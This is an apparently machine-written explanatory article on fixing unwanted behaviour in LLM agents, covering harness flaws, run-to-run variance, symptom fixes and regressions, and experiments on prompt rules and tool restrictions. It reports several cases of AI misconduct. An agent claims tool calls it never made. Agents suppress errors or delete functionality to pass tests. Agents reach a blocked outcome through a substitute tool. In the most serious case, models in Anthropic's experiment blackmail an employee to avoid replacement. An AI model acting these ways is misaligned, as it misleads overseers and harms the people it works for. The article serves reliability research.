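# Fixing the causes of unwanted behaviour in LLM agents, and testing that the fixes hold

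## What counts as an unwanted behaviour in an LLM agent, and what can be changed to fix it?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any function the model can ask a program to run, such as a database query, a shell command or a payment. Developers build agents to write software, browse the web and serve customers, and some do things that nobody asked for or that a rule forbids. An agent is harder to correct than an ordinary program because its behaviour comes from both the model, which nobody programmed line by line, and the software around it.

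The harness is the software around the model, including the prompts, tools, memory, control code, checks and permissions that make the model an agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, dates the term "harness engineering" to February 2026, so the vocabulary is still unsettled. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes a strict definition with four necessary parts: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to decide what enters and leaves the model's context (the text available to the model at a given moment); and controls such as limits and checks.

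The harness sends the model a context that holds the instructions and the record so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for an action. The harness parses the reply and, if it requests an action, runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends everything back. This cycle repeats until the task ends. As a result, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, an agent's next step depends on what the model has just written, whereas programmers fix the order of steps in ordinary software beforehand.

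### Trajectories, and why two runs differ

A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, with the model's messages, its tool calls and the tools' results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat it as one long text that joins these pieces in order:

$$\tau = C_1,\ (G_1, R_1),\ \ldots,\ (G_K, R_K)$$

where $C_1$ is the opening context, $G_k$ is what the model generates at step $k$, $R_k$ is what the environment returns, and $K$ is the number of steps. (The formula fits harnesses that keep the whole history; many shorten it along the way.) A trajectory is not the same as an outcome. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run with the message that it has booked the flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

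The same agent with the same input can produce different trajectories. This is partly by design, because a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the randomness, but in practice some remains. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab that the load on the provider's servers varies, which changes how many requests the machines process in one batch. Batch size can alter the rounding in the arithmetic, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Tools also add variation when a web page changes or a command times out.

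Each step in a run builds on the text before it, so one different token near the start can change the rest of the run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this effect by running three models in two harnesses on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each setting, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs in the same setting. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

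*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) kept the environment from adding variation by giving agents ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input. Six models ran 19 office-style tasks ten times each. They mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1) but agreed less on the arguments they passed to them (0.69). Inconsistent tool sequences predicted failure. In the half of the model-and-task pairs with more consistent sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, against 61.2% in the other half. Differences in arguments, such as two phrasings of one search, did not predict failure, so variation between runs is not a fault in itself. The paper also reports that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, but this is not very surprising, since even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average. The models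 are now old, and all runs used a temperature of 1.0.

### Unwanted behaviour, crashes and missing capabilities

An unwanted behaviour is one that departs from what the developer or user specified, whether or not the agent completed the task. A test that checks only the final answer will miss unwanted behaviour in the steps before it. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues) describes harnesses that return a correct and harmless answer after the agent has opened resources it had no permission to use, or passed information to the wrong agent.

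A crash is easier to notice than a silent error, since the session stops or can no longer continue. Chen, Chen and colleagues compared the two in public bug reports for two command-line agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They kept the 255 reports in which the problem appeared only because the harness mishandled a particular model response. Of these, 71 were crashes. In one, a LangChain agent required its model's output in a fixed format, received a friendly greeting instead, and stopped with a parsing error. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 reports. In these, the agent seemed to run normally and gave a fluent reply, but the result was wrong and no warning appeared. In one Codex case, the agent claimed to have started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network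 traffic, but the harness had no record of these tool calls. The remaining reports concerned visible error messages, endless retries and hangs.

These counts describe what users reported and discussed, not how often each fault happens. The true share of silent errors may well be higher than reported, because users have to notice an error before they can report it. The share also varies widely by product. Crashes made up 37 of LangChain's 47 reports but only 2 of Codex's 82.

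A missing capability is something the model cannot do however the developer sets up its surroundings. In a single run it looks the same as an unwanted behaviour, so the developer needs more runs or a different harness to tell them apart. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on a typical attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% on all five. The agent could therefore do many of the tasks it failed on a given attempt, but not reliably.

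In *Agent Harness Engineering*, a survey still under peer review, Li, Xiao and colleagues report that an engineer at LangChain raised one agent's score from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, by changing parts of its harness (its prompts, the context it received and its self-checks) while keeping the same model. They conclude that reliability depends more on the harness than on the model. That conclusion goes further than their examples, which are all successful harness changes in coding and command-line work. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of harness and model on the same benchmark. It finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. On either account, a developer who sees an agent fail cannot assume that the model lacks the ability.

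### The seven layers of a harness, and the model's training

People who work on agents disagree about where a given fault lies. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that users often asked for safeguards in the harness while developers blamed the model. One Codex report describes a fault that could be blamed on either. When a main agent created a helper agent, the harness copied the main agent's whole conversation into the helper's context, then added an instruction to treat the next message as the helper's own task. The helper's model did not follow that instruction. It acted as though it were the main agent and began creating helpers itself, but the harness had contributed by filling its context with instructions meant for the main agent.

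We need names for the parts of the harness to say which one to change. Li and colleagues divide it into seven layers, and *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists typical flaws in each. The table gives a simplified description of one flaw per layer.

| Layer | What it governs | A typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Execution environment | Where actions run and what isolates them | Files left over from one run affect the next |
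| Tool interface | How the agent finds, understands and calls tools | An ambiguous description leads the model to pass the wrong value |
| Context and memory | What the model sees at each step | A summary drops a rule or an earlier result |
| Lifecycle | The loop, retries, task state and stopping | The agent declares the task finished too early |
| Observability | Logs of calls, errors, costs and changes | The log omits the error that would explain a failure |
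| Verification | Checks on intermediate and final results | A check accepts a task whose intended effect never happened |
| Governance | Permissions, approvals and audit trails | A high-impact action goes ahead without approval |

Other divisions are possible. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a study that divides eleven production harnesses into seven subsystems, including the connection to the model and the mechanism for adding extensions, but has no separate category for observability. Li and colleagues separate observability and governance from the rest because each has its own software and different teams usually own them. These boundaries are drawn for convenience, and a single failure often crosses several of them.

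Chen, Wang and colleagues describe a failure that involved both the model and the harness. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps, an agent had to request a payment. It had read documentation saying that the request needed the other person's email address, but it left the address out and the request failed. The harness caught the error and recorded the step as a success, although nothing in the payment app had changed. The code that decides when a task may end accepted that record and let the agent declare the job complete. The model made the first mistake, and the harness then hid the error (observability), failed to check for the expected payment request (verification) and ended the run (lifecycle).

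The model's training, which sets its numerical parameters from data and feedback, lies outside all seven layers. Training can leave a model with a tendency that isn't specified anywhere in the harness, such as claiming to have done checks that it never did, and the model can keep that tendency in other harnesses. Developers can edit prompts, tool descriptions and code directly. Changing the parameters means training the model further, which Chen, Wang and colleagues call typically expensive, and many teams that build agents on another company's model have little or no say in its training. Even when the cause lies in training, developers can still use the harness to limit the damage.

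### What developers of 30 agents change

Chen, Wang and colleagues base their list of flaws on the development history of 30 popular open-source agents. They collected about 57,780 problem reports, proposed changes, accepted changes and release notes from GitHub. An LLM-based agent sorted these records, and people inspected samples, refined the method and audited the result. The agent marked 26,174 records (45.3%) as related to the harness, including some from every project. Flaws turned up in all seven layers. The most common sources were lifecycle, tool interface and observability, each with flaws in 29 of the 30 agents. Lifecycle flaws were more common in agents built for long tasks, and verification flaws were more common in projects built around benchmarks.

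The 45.3% is a share of development records, not of failures. One fault can produce several records, such as a report, a proposed change, an accepted change and a release note, and a harness-related record may not describe misbehaviour. The repositories contain the code around a model but not its training history, so the study could not measure how often training was at fault. It does support the narrower claim that harness flaws are common and not confined to prompts. The paper uses this finding to motivate HarnessFix, an automated method for repairing harnesses.

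*SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) studied 930 faulty agent programs and their repairs, most of them from Stack Overflow, and also found that few of the fixes, only 5–7%, changed a prompt. Many of the others added a missing step or parameter, or changed the version of a software library. Such fixes repair ordinary programming faults that tend to stop an agent from working at all, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a prompt is to blame when a working agent breaks a rule.

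### A constructed incident

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer customers and allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds. For each order, the lookup tool returns the items, the price and only one date, that of the latest shipment. A customer bought a lamp 45 days ago, but the parcel went missing and the shop sent a replacement 10 days ago. When the customer asks for a refund, the agent looks up the order, sees the date from 10 days ago, concludes that the order is within the limit, pays the refund and politely confirms it.

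The refund is an unwanted behaviour because it broke the shop's policy, even though the customer got what they asked for. Nothing crashed, and the trajectory contains no error message. The model could also compare a date with a limit, since it did that correctly with the date it had.

The root cause of a failure is the factor whose correction removes the whole class of failures, not only the observed one. Here, the root cause is that the lookup tool doesn't return the purchase date, which is a flaw in the tool interface. For an order both bought and shipped 10 days ago, the agent would see the same date, but the right answer would be the opposite. A more careful model might have noticed that it was reading a shipping date, but it would still have had no purchase date to check. The same failure can affect any order that the shop sent, or resent, so long after the sale that the two dates fall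 on different sides of the limit.

A symptom fix is a change that stops the observed failure but leaves its root cause in place. In the shop, a symptom fix would be any change that makes the agent refuse to refund this lamp but still leaves it unable to find out when a customer bought something.

A regression is behaviour that was right before a change and is wrong after it. Suppose the agent correctly refunds an order bought 20 days ago, but refuses the same request after a later change. That change has introduced a new fault, even if it fixed the problem with the lamp. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make it less wordy. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, and weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Broader tests later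 revealed a 3% drop in quality on two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

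## Why can hiding a tool or adding a prompt rule pass the original test and fail on new cases?

The test that exposes a failure covers one situation, but the root cause usually produces the same failure in many others. A fix must correct the agent's behaviour in all of them without breaking it in situations the agent already handles correctly. Rerunning the original test checks only one of the failing situations and none of those the agent already handles correctly, so a change can pass it and still leave most of the failures in place, introduce new ones, or both.

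Research on ordinary software arrived at these two conditions long before LLM agents existed. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, call them coverage and disruption. Write $\mathrm{cov}(f)$ for the situations in $F$ that a fix $f$ corrects, and $B_f$ for the situations in $G$ that it breaks. An ideal fix satisfies

$$\mathrm{cov}(f) = F \quad \text{and} \quad B_f = \varnothing.$$

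They observe that programmers usually rerun a program with the input that triggered the bug and move on if no error appears. In one of their examples, a bug in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, took three fixes in three months. The first fix passed the original test but missed one type of function call. The second handled every input that had triggered the bug, but broke other behaviour. Only the third resolved the bug and passed the regression tests.

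Either condition is easy to meet alone. Changing nothing preserves all of $G$, and removing every tool that can pay a customer stops all wrongful payments. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) calls the corresponding faults incomplete fixing and regression introduction. In the worst case of incomplete fixing, a patch corrects only the exact input in the failing test. The online shop's agent refunded a lamp bought 45 days earlier because it could see only the date of the replacement parcel. The equivalent patch for that agent would be a rule never to refund that one order number.

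Deleting something is often the easiest way to pass a test. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined three programs that searched automatically for code changes that would pass a set of tests. One of them, GenProg, had produced 110 changes that passed, and 104 of these amounted to deleting functionality. It correctly fixed only 2 of 105 defects. The deletions passed because the tests barely exercised the code that GenProg removed. Hiding an agent's tool passes for the same reason if no test needs the tool. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of crashes in an operating-system kernel, describes LLM agents writing similar patches, which leave a function early to avoid the crash without fixing the underlying fault.

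### The two conditions when runs vary

*The bug fix paradox*, a post by the makers of the coding agent Kiro, states the second condition strictly. The patched code must behave identically to the original except when something triggers the bug. An LLM agent can't meet that standard even if nobody changes it, because two runs of the same agent differ. We therefore need to restate both conditions as probabilities.

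Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the agent behaves correctly in situation $x$ before the change, and $p_1(x)$ the same probability afterwards. If the developer requires a reliability of $1-\varepsilon$, then $F$ contains the situations where $p_0(x)$ falls short of that level because of the cause in question, and $G$ those where it reaches it. The fix must satisfy

$$p_1(x) \ge 1-\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } x \in F, \qquad p_1(x) \ge p_0(x) - \delta \ \text{ for every } x \in G,$$

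where $\delta$ is the largest drop that the developer will tolerate.

A single pass on the original test is weaker evidence when an agent's behaviour varies between runs. If the agent wrongly pays for the lamp in 60% of runs, an unchanged agent passes one rerun 40% of the time. A new line in the prompt may therefore seem to have fixed the problem when the agent passed by chance. *If You Didn't Fix It, It Ain't Fixed*, a page from a UNSW debugging course, advises programmers to check that the bug returns when they remove the fix. With an agent, that check requires repeated runs with and without the change.

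No developer can test every situation, so averages have to stand in for the two conditions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, a method for improving harnesses automatically, track a fix rate (success on tasks that the original agent failed) and a regression rate (failure on tasks that it passed). Suppose a share $w$ of all requests falls in $F$, and the original agent is always wrong there and always right elsewhere. With a fix rate $c$ and a regression rate $r$, the share of requests that the agent handles correctly changes by

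$$\Delta = w\,c - (1-w)\,r.$$

If 2% of requests fall in $F$, a fix that corrects all of them but breaks 3% of the others gives $\Delta = 0.02 - 0.0294$, a loss of about one percentage point. Because failures are usually rarer than correct behaviour, even a low regression rate can cancel the gain from correcting every failure. The formula weights all mistakes equally, though, and a shop might mind a wrongful payment more than a wrongful refusal. A good average can also hide one type of request that fails every time.

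### Four fixes for one refund

For the shop, we can write down $F$ exactly. Let $b$ be the number of days since the customer bought the order and $s$ the number of days since its latest shipment. The policy allows a payment when $b \le 30$, but the agent pays when $s \le 30$. The shop does not ship an order before selling it, so $s$ is never larger than $b$, and the agent goes wrong exactly when

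$$s \le 30 < b.$$

The agent therefore sometimes pays refunds that it should refuse, but never refuses a refund that the policy allows.

Suppose the agent also has a tool that issues store credit, with the same 30-day limit. Four cases will be enough to compare fixes. The first is the original request. In the second, the same customer asks for store credit on the same order. In the third, a different customer wants a refund on an order they placed 45 days ago, which the shop sent in two parcels, the second one 10 days ago. In the fourth, a customer who placed an order 12 days ago and received a replacement for a lost parcel is entitled to a refund.

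Before testing, the developer has to define correct behaviour as well as the error. Kiro's post warns that without such a definition, an agent asked to fix a bug can suppress the error message and report the bug as fixed. Here, a case passes if the customer receives money or credit when the policy allows it and receives neither when it doesn't. The table assumes that customers with a replacement mention it, since the lookup tool doesn't show it, and that the model applies the prompt rule as worded.

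| Fix | Original request (refuse) | Store credit, same order (refuse) | Bought 45 days ago, second parcel 10 days ago (refuse) | Reshipped, bought 12 days ago (refund) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail: pays | Fail: issues credit | Fail: pays | Pass |
| Hide the refund tool | Pass: cannot pay | Fail: issues credit | Pass: cannot pay | Fail: cannot pay |
| Add the rule "do not refund reshipped orders" | Pass: rule applies | Fail: rule covers only refunds | Fail: order has two parcels but no replacement | Fail: rule blocks a valid refund |
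| Return the purchase date and check it inside both payment tools | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both partial fixes, hiding the tool and adding the rule, pass the original test but break the case of the 12-day-old order, which belongs to $G$. Without any fix, the agent handles that order correctly even though it reads the wrong date, because both dates fall within the limit.

Gu and colleagues count one fix as better than another if it corrects at least the same failing situations and breaks no additional ones. On these four cases, hiding the tool is better than the prompt rule because it also stops the refund on the two-parcel order and breaks nothing else. If we add an ordinary order, bought 20 days ago and shipped once, neither fix is better than the other, because the agent can't refund that order without the tool but still can under the prompt rule. The comparison depends heavily on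 how much of $G$ the developer thinks to include.

The last fix works because it puts the missing fact where the decision depends on it. With the purchase date in the lookup result, the model can refuse for the right reason and explain the refusal to the customer, but it sees two dates and could still use the wrong one. The check inside the payment tools compares the purchase date with the limit whatever the model concludes, but a check alone would let the agent promise a refund and then fail to pay it. *ANNEAL* (2026), a system that repairs agents by editing their procedures, made a similar fix after a payment failure. It added a condition to the hotel-booking operation itself, requiring a card that isn't blocked.

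### Another route to the same outcome

Hiding the refund tool removes one way to pay the customer, but the agent still treats the order as eligible and still has the goal of satisfying the request. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) points out that an agent may pick other tools, reorder its steps or build a different workflow to reach the same goal. In the shop, the agent can offer store credit instead. It might even offer this unprompted to the customer with the lamp, so hiding the tool may not pass the original test in every run.

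Developers usually want an agent to find another way when a tool fails. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made an important tool return an error and supplied a substitute. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all models from 2025, switched to the substitute in 76% to 78% of 300 cases, which the benchmark treats as good recovery. But unless the context includes the reason a tool is missing, a model can't tell whether it broke or the developer removed it to prevent something. In separate cases, the benchmark removed a tool the task couldn't be done without. GPT-5 recognised this and declined 75% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 16% of the time.

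A restriction therefore has to prevent the outcome, not just block one tool that leads to it. In the shop, the outcome is any transfer of value on an order older than 30 days, and two tools can cause it. An agent with a general-purpose tool, such as a command line, can reach an outcome in more ways than anyone can list.

### Rules narrower or broader than the cause

The developer based the rule against refunding reshipped orders on the original incident, in which the shop had sent a replacement. But reshipping is only one reason the shipping date can differ from the purchase date. The dates can also differ when an order ships in two parcels, or when the shop holds it for a month because the lamp is out of stock. The word "refund" is also too narrow, because the limit covers store credit too. A model may interpret the word to include credit in some runs and not in others.

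Rules in code can also be too narrow. For *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) spent six weeks recording the mistakes of coding agents in his own collection of notes and scripts. Outdated documentation was the most common problem, so he added automatic checks for it. Each check targeted one form of the problem, and another form appeared within one to nine days. After he added a check for files that must change together, a wave of outdated counts appeared. He added checks for those, and then references to scripts that no longer existed appeared. This is one person's repository, but it illustrates how a developer can keep fixing instances of a problem without fixing its cause.

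The same rule is too broad for the customer who placed an order 12 days ago. It treats reshipping as a sign of lateness because the two happened to coincide in the original incident. A test that contains only that incident can't separate them.

*Insights Generator* (2026) traces a larger regression to one overly broad instruction. An automated process for improving an agent added a sentence telling it to write its best estimate when unsure of a value, instead of leaving it blank. The test score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, and 12 of the 13 new failures came from filling cells that should have stayed empty. Code changes can also be too broad. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, a change that diverted every use of a common messaging tool disrupted many unrelated tasks.

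A fix can be both too narrow and too broad, like the rule in the table. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds this pattern in security repairs that filter a program's output. Such filters may stop the known attacks but miss equivalent behaviour elsewhere, or reject harmless text that looks similar. In the shop, a filter that blocked replies containing "refund" would miss store credit and stop the agent from explaining the refund policy.

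### A rule that competes with other instructions

The model weighs a new prompt rule together with the rest of the prompt. Suppose the shop's prompt already contains the line "if we lost the parcel, put things right for the customer". The shop lost the parcel of the customer with the lamp, so that line is a reason to pay, but the new rule forbids it. The prompt doesn't specify which has priority. The model might refuse a polite request in the original test but pay when an angry customer dwells on the lost parcel.

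Such conflicts can build up because developers add rules more readily than they remove them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% reported changing rules to correct an agent's mistakes, most often by appending a prohibition, and a study of 1,867 repositories that found older instructions less likely to be deleted. It is unclear how much harm this does. He also cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found no statistically significant effect of file length, order or conflicting instructions on how well agents followed their instructions. Conflicting rules may therefore explain why a fix failed, but finding a conflict doesn't show that it caused the failure.

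A rule can also have no effect even when it is correct and nothing conflicts with it. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), one model ignored a newly required warning step, and another rule was in a troubleshooting section that the agents never reached. Repeating such a rule in stronger words may not help. *Skill Transfer* (2026), a method for adapting written procedures to weaker agents, rules out adding more guidance once an edit has left a failure unchanged, and instead replaces the old instruction with a different mechanism, such as a required step or a forced stop.

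### A rule that the model follows on false data

Telling the shop's agent to "always check the purchase date before paying" would only make it check the shipping date again, because that is the only date it has.

There is a limit to what any wording can achieve here. Imagine that two customers send the same message about the same kind of lamp, and neither mentions a lost parcel. One bought the lamp 45 days ago and received a replacement 10 days ago. The other bought it 10 days ago and received it in the first parcel. The lookup tool returns the same items, price and date for both. Apart from names and order numbers that reveal nothing about the date, the model receives the same context $c$, and it therefore pays with the same probability $q(c)$. Since it should refuse the 45-day-old purchase and refund the 10-day-old one,

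$$p(\text{correct} \mid 45 \text{ days}) + p(\text{correct} \mid 10 \text{ days}) = \bigl(1-q(c)\bigr) + q(c) = 1.$$

A stricter prompt lowers $q(c)$. This makes the agent more likely to act correctly on the 45-day-old purchase, but less likely, by the same amount, to do so on the 10-day-old one. No prompt can raise the probability of acting correctly above one half for both purchases if the context is the same for both.

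The agent can solve this problem only by getting more information. A prompt could tell it to ask the customer when they bought the lamp, but that works only if customers remember correctly and answer honestly. The rule about reshipped orders has the same weakness, since the model can apply it only when the customer mentions the replacement. The missing information also explains how a warning to be careful can pass the original test. The warning may make the agent hesitant enough to refuse the lamp refund, and nobody notices that it now refuses valid refunds too.

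### When a restriction or a rule removes the cause

Removing a tool is a full repair if the agent never needed it. Suppose the shop's agent could also delete customer accounts, although none of its tasks required this, and one day it deleted one. The root cause would be that the agent could delete accounts at all. Removing the tool breaks nothing in $G$, because no situation there depends on it, and it corrects all of $F$ if no other tool can delete an account.

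Removing unneeded tools may also improve other behaviour. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, the share of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% for GPT-5 and from 79.3% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models planned only their next few steps, the drop was only 6.7 percentage points for GPT-5 and about one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the weaker models changed little in either setting. A long list of tools isn't always harmful, but an unneeded tool may do harm and has no benefit.

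A prompt rule can also be the right repair. If the lookup tool had always returned the purchase date but nobody had told the agent about the 30-day limit, the missing instruction would be the root cause. Stating the limit for both refunds and credit would then address every case in $F$, because the model would have the rule and the purchase date needed to apply it. The model might still not follow the rule reliably enough, so a shop with a lot of money at stake might also want a check in the payment tools.

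Even an incorrect restriction can help a developer find the cause of a failure. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a program that could only delete functionality. It correctly fixed three defects, but its deletions often identified the exact lines that needed changing. Similarly, if hiding a tool stops a failure, the developer at least knows that the failure involved that tool.

### Containment while the cause remains

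Containment limits the harm from a failure but leaves its cause in place, while repair removes the cause. Restricting an agent's tools can do either. Removing the account-deletion tool repairs the fault, whereas hiding the refund tool at best contains it.

Containment makes sense when the failure does more damage than losing the function would, and when a repair will take time. Until the lookup tool returns the purchase date, the shop could hide both payment tools and send every request for money or credit to its staff, who can look up the date themselves. The agent would stop making wrongful payments, and customers entitled to a refund would still get it, though they would wait longer. Hiding only the refund tool is worse containment, because the agent could still issue store credit and those customers would have no one to ask for their refund.

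ClearView, which Qi and colleagues also discuss, is a precedent from ordinary software. It patches running programs so that they survive attacks and otherwise fatal errors. It successfully patched 9 of 10 security vulnerabilities, and Qi and colleagues could confirm at least 4 of those patches as correct. Such a patch is useful even if someone must replace it later, because it keeps the program running under attack.

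*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a fix that stops the triggering example but breaks a small part of the feature is strictly worse than no fix, because it provides false assurance and masks the underlying fault. "Strictly worse" seems too strong for a shop that loses money on every wrongful refund, but false assurance is a real danger when the developer records containment as a repair, closes the report and stops looking for the cause. To avoid this, the developer can keep the report open, keep the unsolved cases in the test set as known failures, and write down what has to happen before the restriction can be removed.

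A temporary restriction may stay in place long after anyone needs it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures on a newer model, three times each with the fix and three times without. The agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. With so few runs, he can't rule out that the failures would return occasionally. But a developer can test any temporary rule the same way, by running the original cases without it and keeping it only if the failure comes back.

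## How well do prompt rules and tool restrictions hold up in experiments?

In experiments, prompt rules often change an agent's behaviour, sometimes by a lot, but they are less reliable at changing it only in the situations where it was wrong. Restrictions and checks in code have a better record when they act directly on the cause of a failure, though the agent can sometimes still reach the same outcome another way. Several of the studies are small, and some use models that have since been replaced.

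### An instruction to leave working code alone

Open bug reports often describe bugs that someone has already fixed. A coding agent given such a report should find that nothing is wrong and leave the code alone. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested whether agents do this, using 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. They gave the agent a copy of each project that already contained the developers' fix. Their benchmark, FixedBench, counts any change to executable code as a failure but ignores edits to tests, comments and documentation. Having memorised the developers' fix would not help a model, since the fix was already in place.

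The researchers tested five models in coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini-CLI. The models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers then varied the prompt for two of the models. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code unchanged.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
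| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. In Sonnet 4.6's trajectories with that instruction, the agent recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs, almost as often as with the last prompt (81.0%), but it edited the code much more often. Both rates are approximate, because another model labelled the trajectories and agreed only partly with human labels. The agent had the right information but still behaved as if the task required an edit. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its share of correct decisions only from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is within the margin of error. Adding a sentence that made doing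 nothing an acceptable result did help.

That sentence also worked in harder conditions. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's change history and left the agent to install the software it needed, the last prompt still raised the share of correct decisions from 50.0% to 72.9% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 52.5% to 85.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. It did no measurable harm on ordinary, unfixed bugs. A developer who ran only these tests would have considered the problem solved.

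The last prompt made the agents perform worse when the code contained a failed fix. For 150 bug reports, the researchers inserted an incorrect fix written by a weaker model, so the agent still needed to change the code. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the last prompt, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The rule had made both agents more likely to conclude that no change was needed, whether or not that was true.

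Few repairs were lost as a result. Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% of the half-fixed cases without the rule and 6.0% with it, while GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3% without it and 2.9% with it. Both differences are within the margin of error, since the agents rarely succeeded even when they did edit the code. But an agent that reports a bug as fixed when it is still present could also lead maintainers to close the report, so whether the rule is worth having depends on how many of a project's open reports concern bugs that are already fixed and how many concern bugs that are only half fixed.

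### Bans on particular behaviour

The sentence that worked for stale bug reports told the agent what to do instead of editing. A ban that names only what to avoid may lead an agent to avoid it everywhere. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw this in *TraceML* when they tried to make an agent work more like a skilled person. They compared human and agent entries in Kaggle competitions, where entrants build models that predict hidden data, and turned the differences into a prompt of about a thousand tokens. A Codex agent running GPT-5.4 mini then worked for 12 hours on each of seven competitions, with and without the prompt. In the runs with the prompt, the harness also sent the agent a list of self-check questions every 30 minutes.

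One line in the agent's prompt banned hold-out splits, in which a developer sets aside one fixed slice of the data to judge a model. The prompt required cross-validation instead, which rotates the slice. The agent's use of hold-out splits fell to zero, while the top tenth of human competitors used them in about a quarter of their code versions.

It isn't clear that this did any harm. The agent's scores rose in five of the seven competitions and stayed within the noise in the other two, and human entrants who relied on hold-out splits tended to place lower. The overshoot would matter more for a practice that is the right choice a quarter of the time. Yan and colleagues ran each condition at most twice and tested the prompt mostly as a whole, so the scores can't be attributed to any single line. In their results table, reminders without the advice beat the baseline in three competitions, though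 the full prompt did better in all three. This contradicts their claim that reminders alone scored at or below the baseline everywhere, which they use to argue that the advice mattered and the repetition didn't.

The same prompt told the agent not to stay on one kind of work for too long, and the reminders asked whether it had. This instruction didn't work. The main focus of the agent's code changed in 2.2% of steps with the prompt and 7.1% without it, compared with 13% to 14% for the human groups. The agent may have obeyed the ban on a technique but not this instruction because a banned technique is easy to recognise in a single edit, while getting stuck shows only over many steps.

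A ban can even make the banned behaviour more common. Cho (2026), in *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, describes an agent that questions physics students to find out whether they understand Newton's laws. The agent must not reveal whether an answer is right, because students who know they are right have no reason to keep thinking. The model kept praising correct answers, so Cho gave it a list of phrases it must never use, and praise increased. Cho suspects that the list showed the model the tone it was supposed to avoid. Cho then replaced the list with a few permitted opening phrases and the principle that replies to correct and wrong answers must be indistinguishable. In eight test sessions designed to draw out praise, none of the agent's 16 replies contained praise.

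This is weak evidence that banning phrases backfires. Cho gives no counts of praise before and after the list, so the increase could be small or could reflect ordinary variation between runs. Cho introduced the principle and the permitted phrases together, so either might have caused the change that followed. Cho also wrote both the simulated students and the rules for scoring them. Models from one family played both the students and the agent, and no real student had used the agent.

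Another of Cho's prompt rules made the agent write down which set of questions it had chosen for a class before acting on that choice. The agent had often picked the wrong set, but with the rule in place it chose correctly in every check. Other faults, such as unprompted sympathy, persisted through all eight versions of the prompt, and some came back after Cho had fixed them.

In Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiment, models worked as email agents at invented companies, and some blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. Directly telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but didn't stop it. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current ones would follow the same prohibitions.

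### Correcting an outdated rule or deleting it

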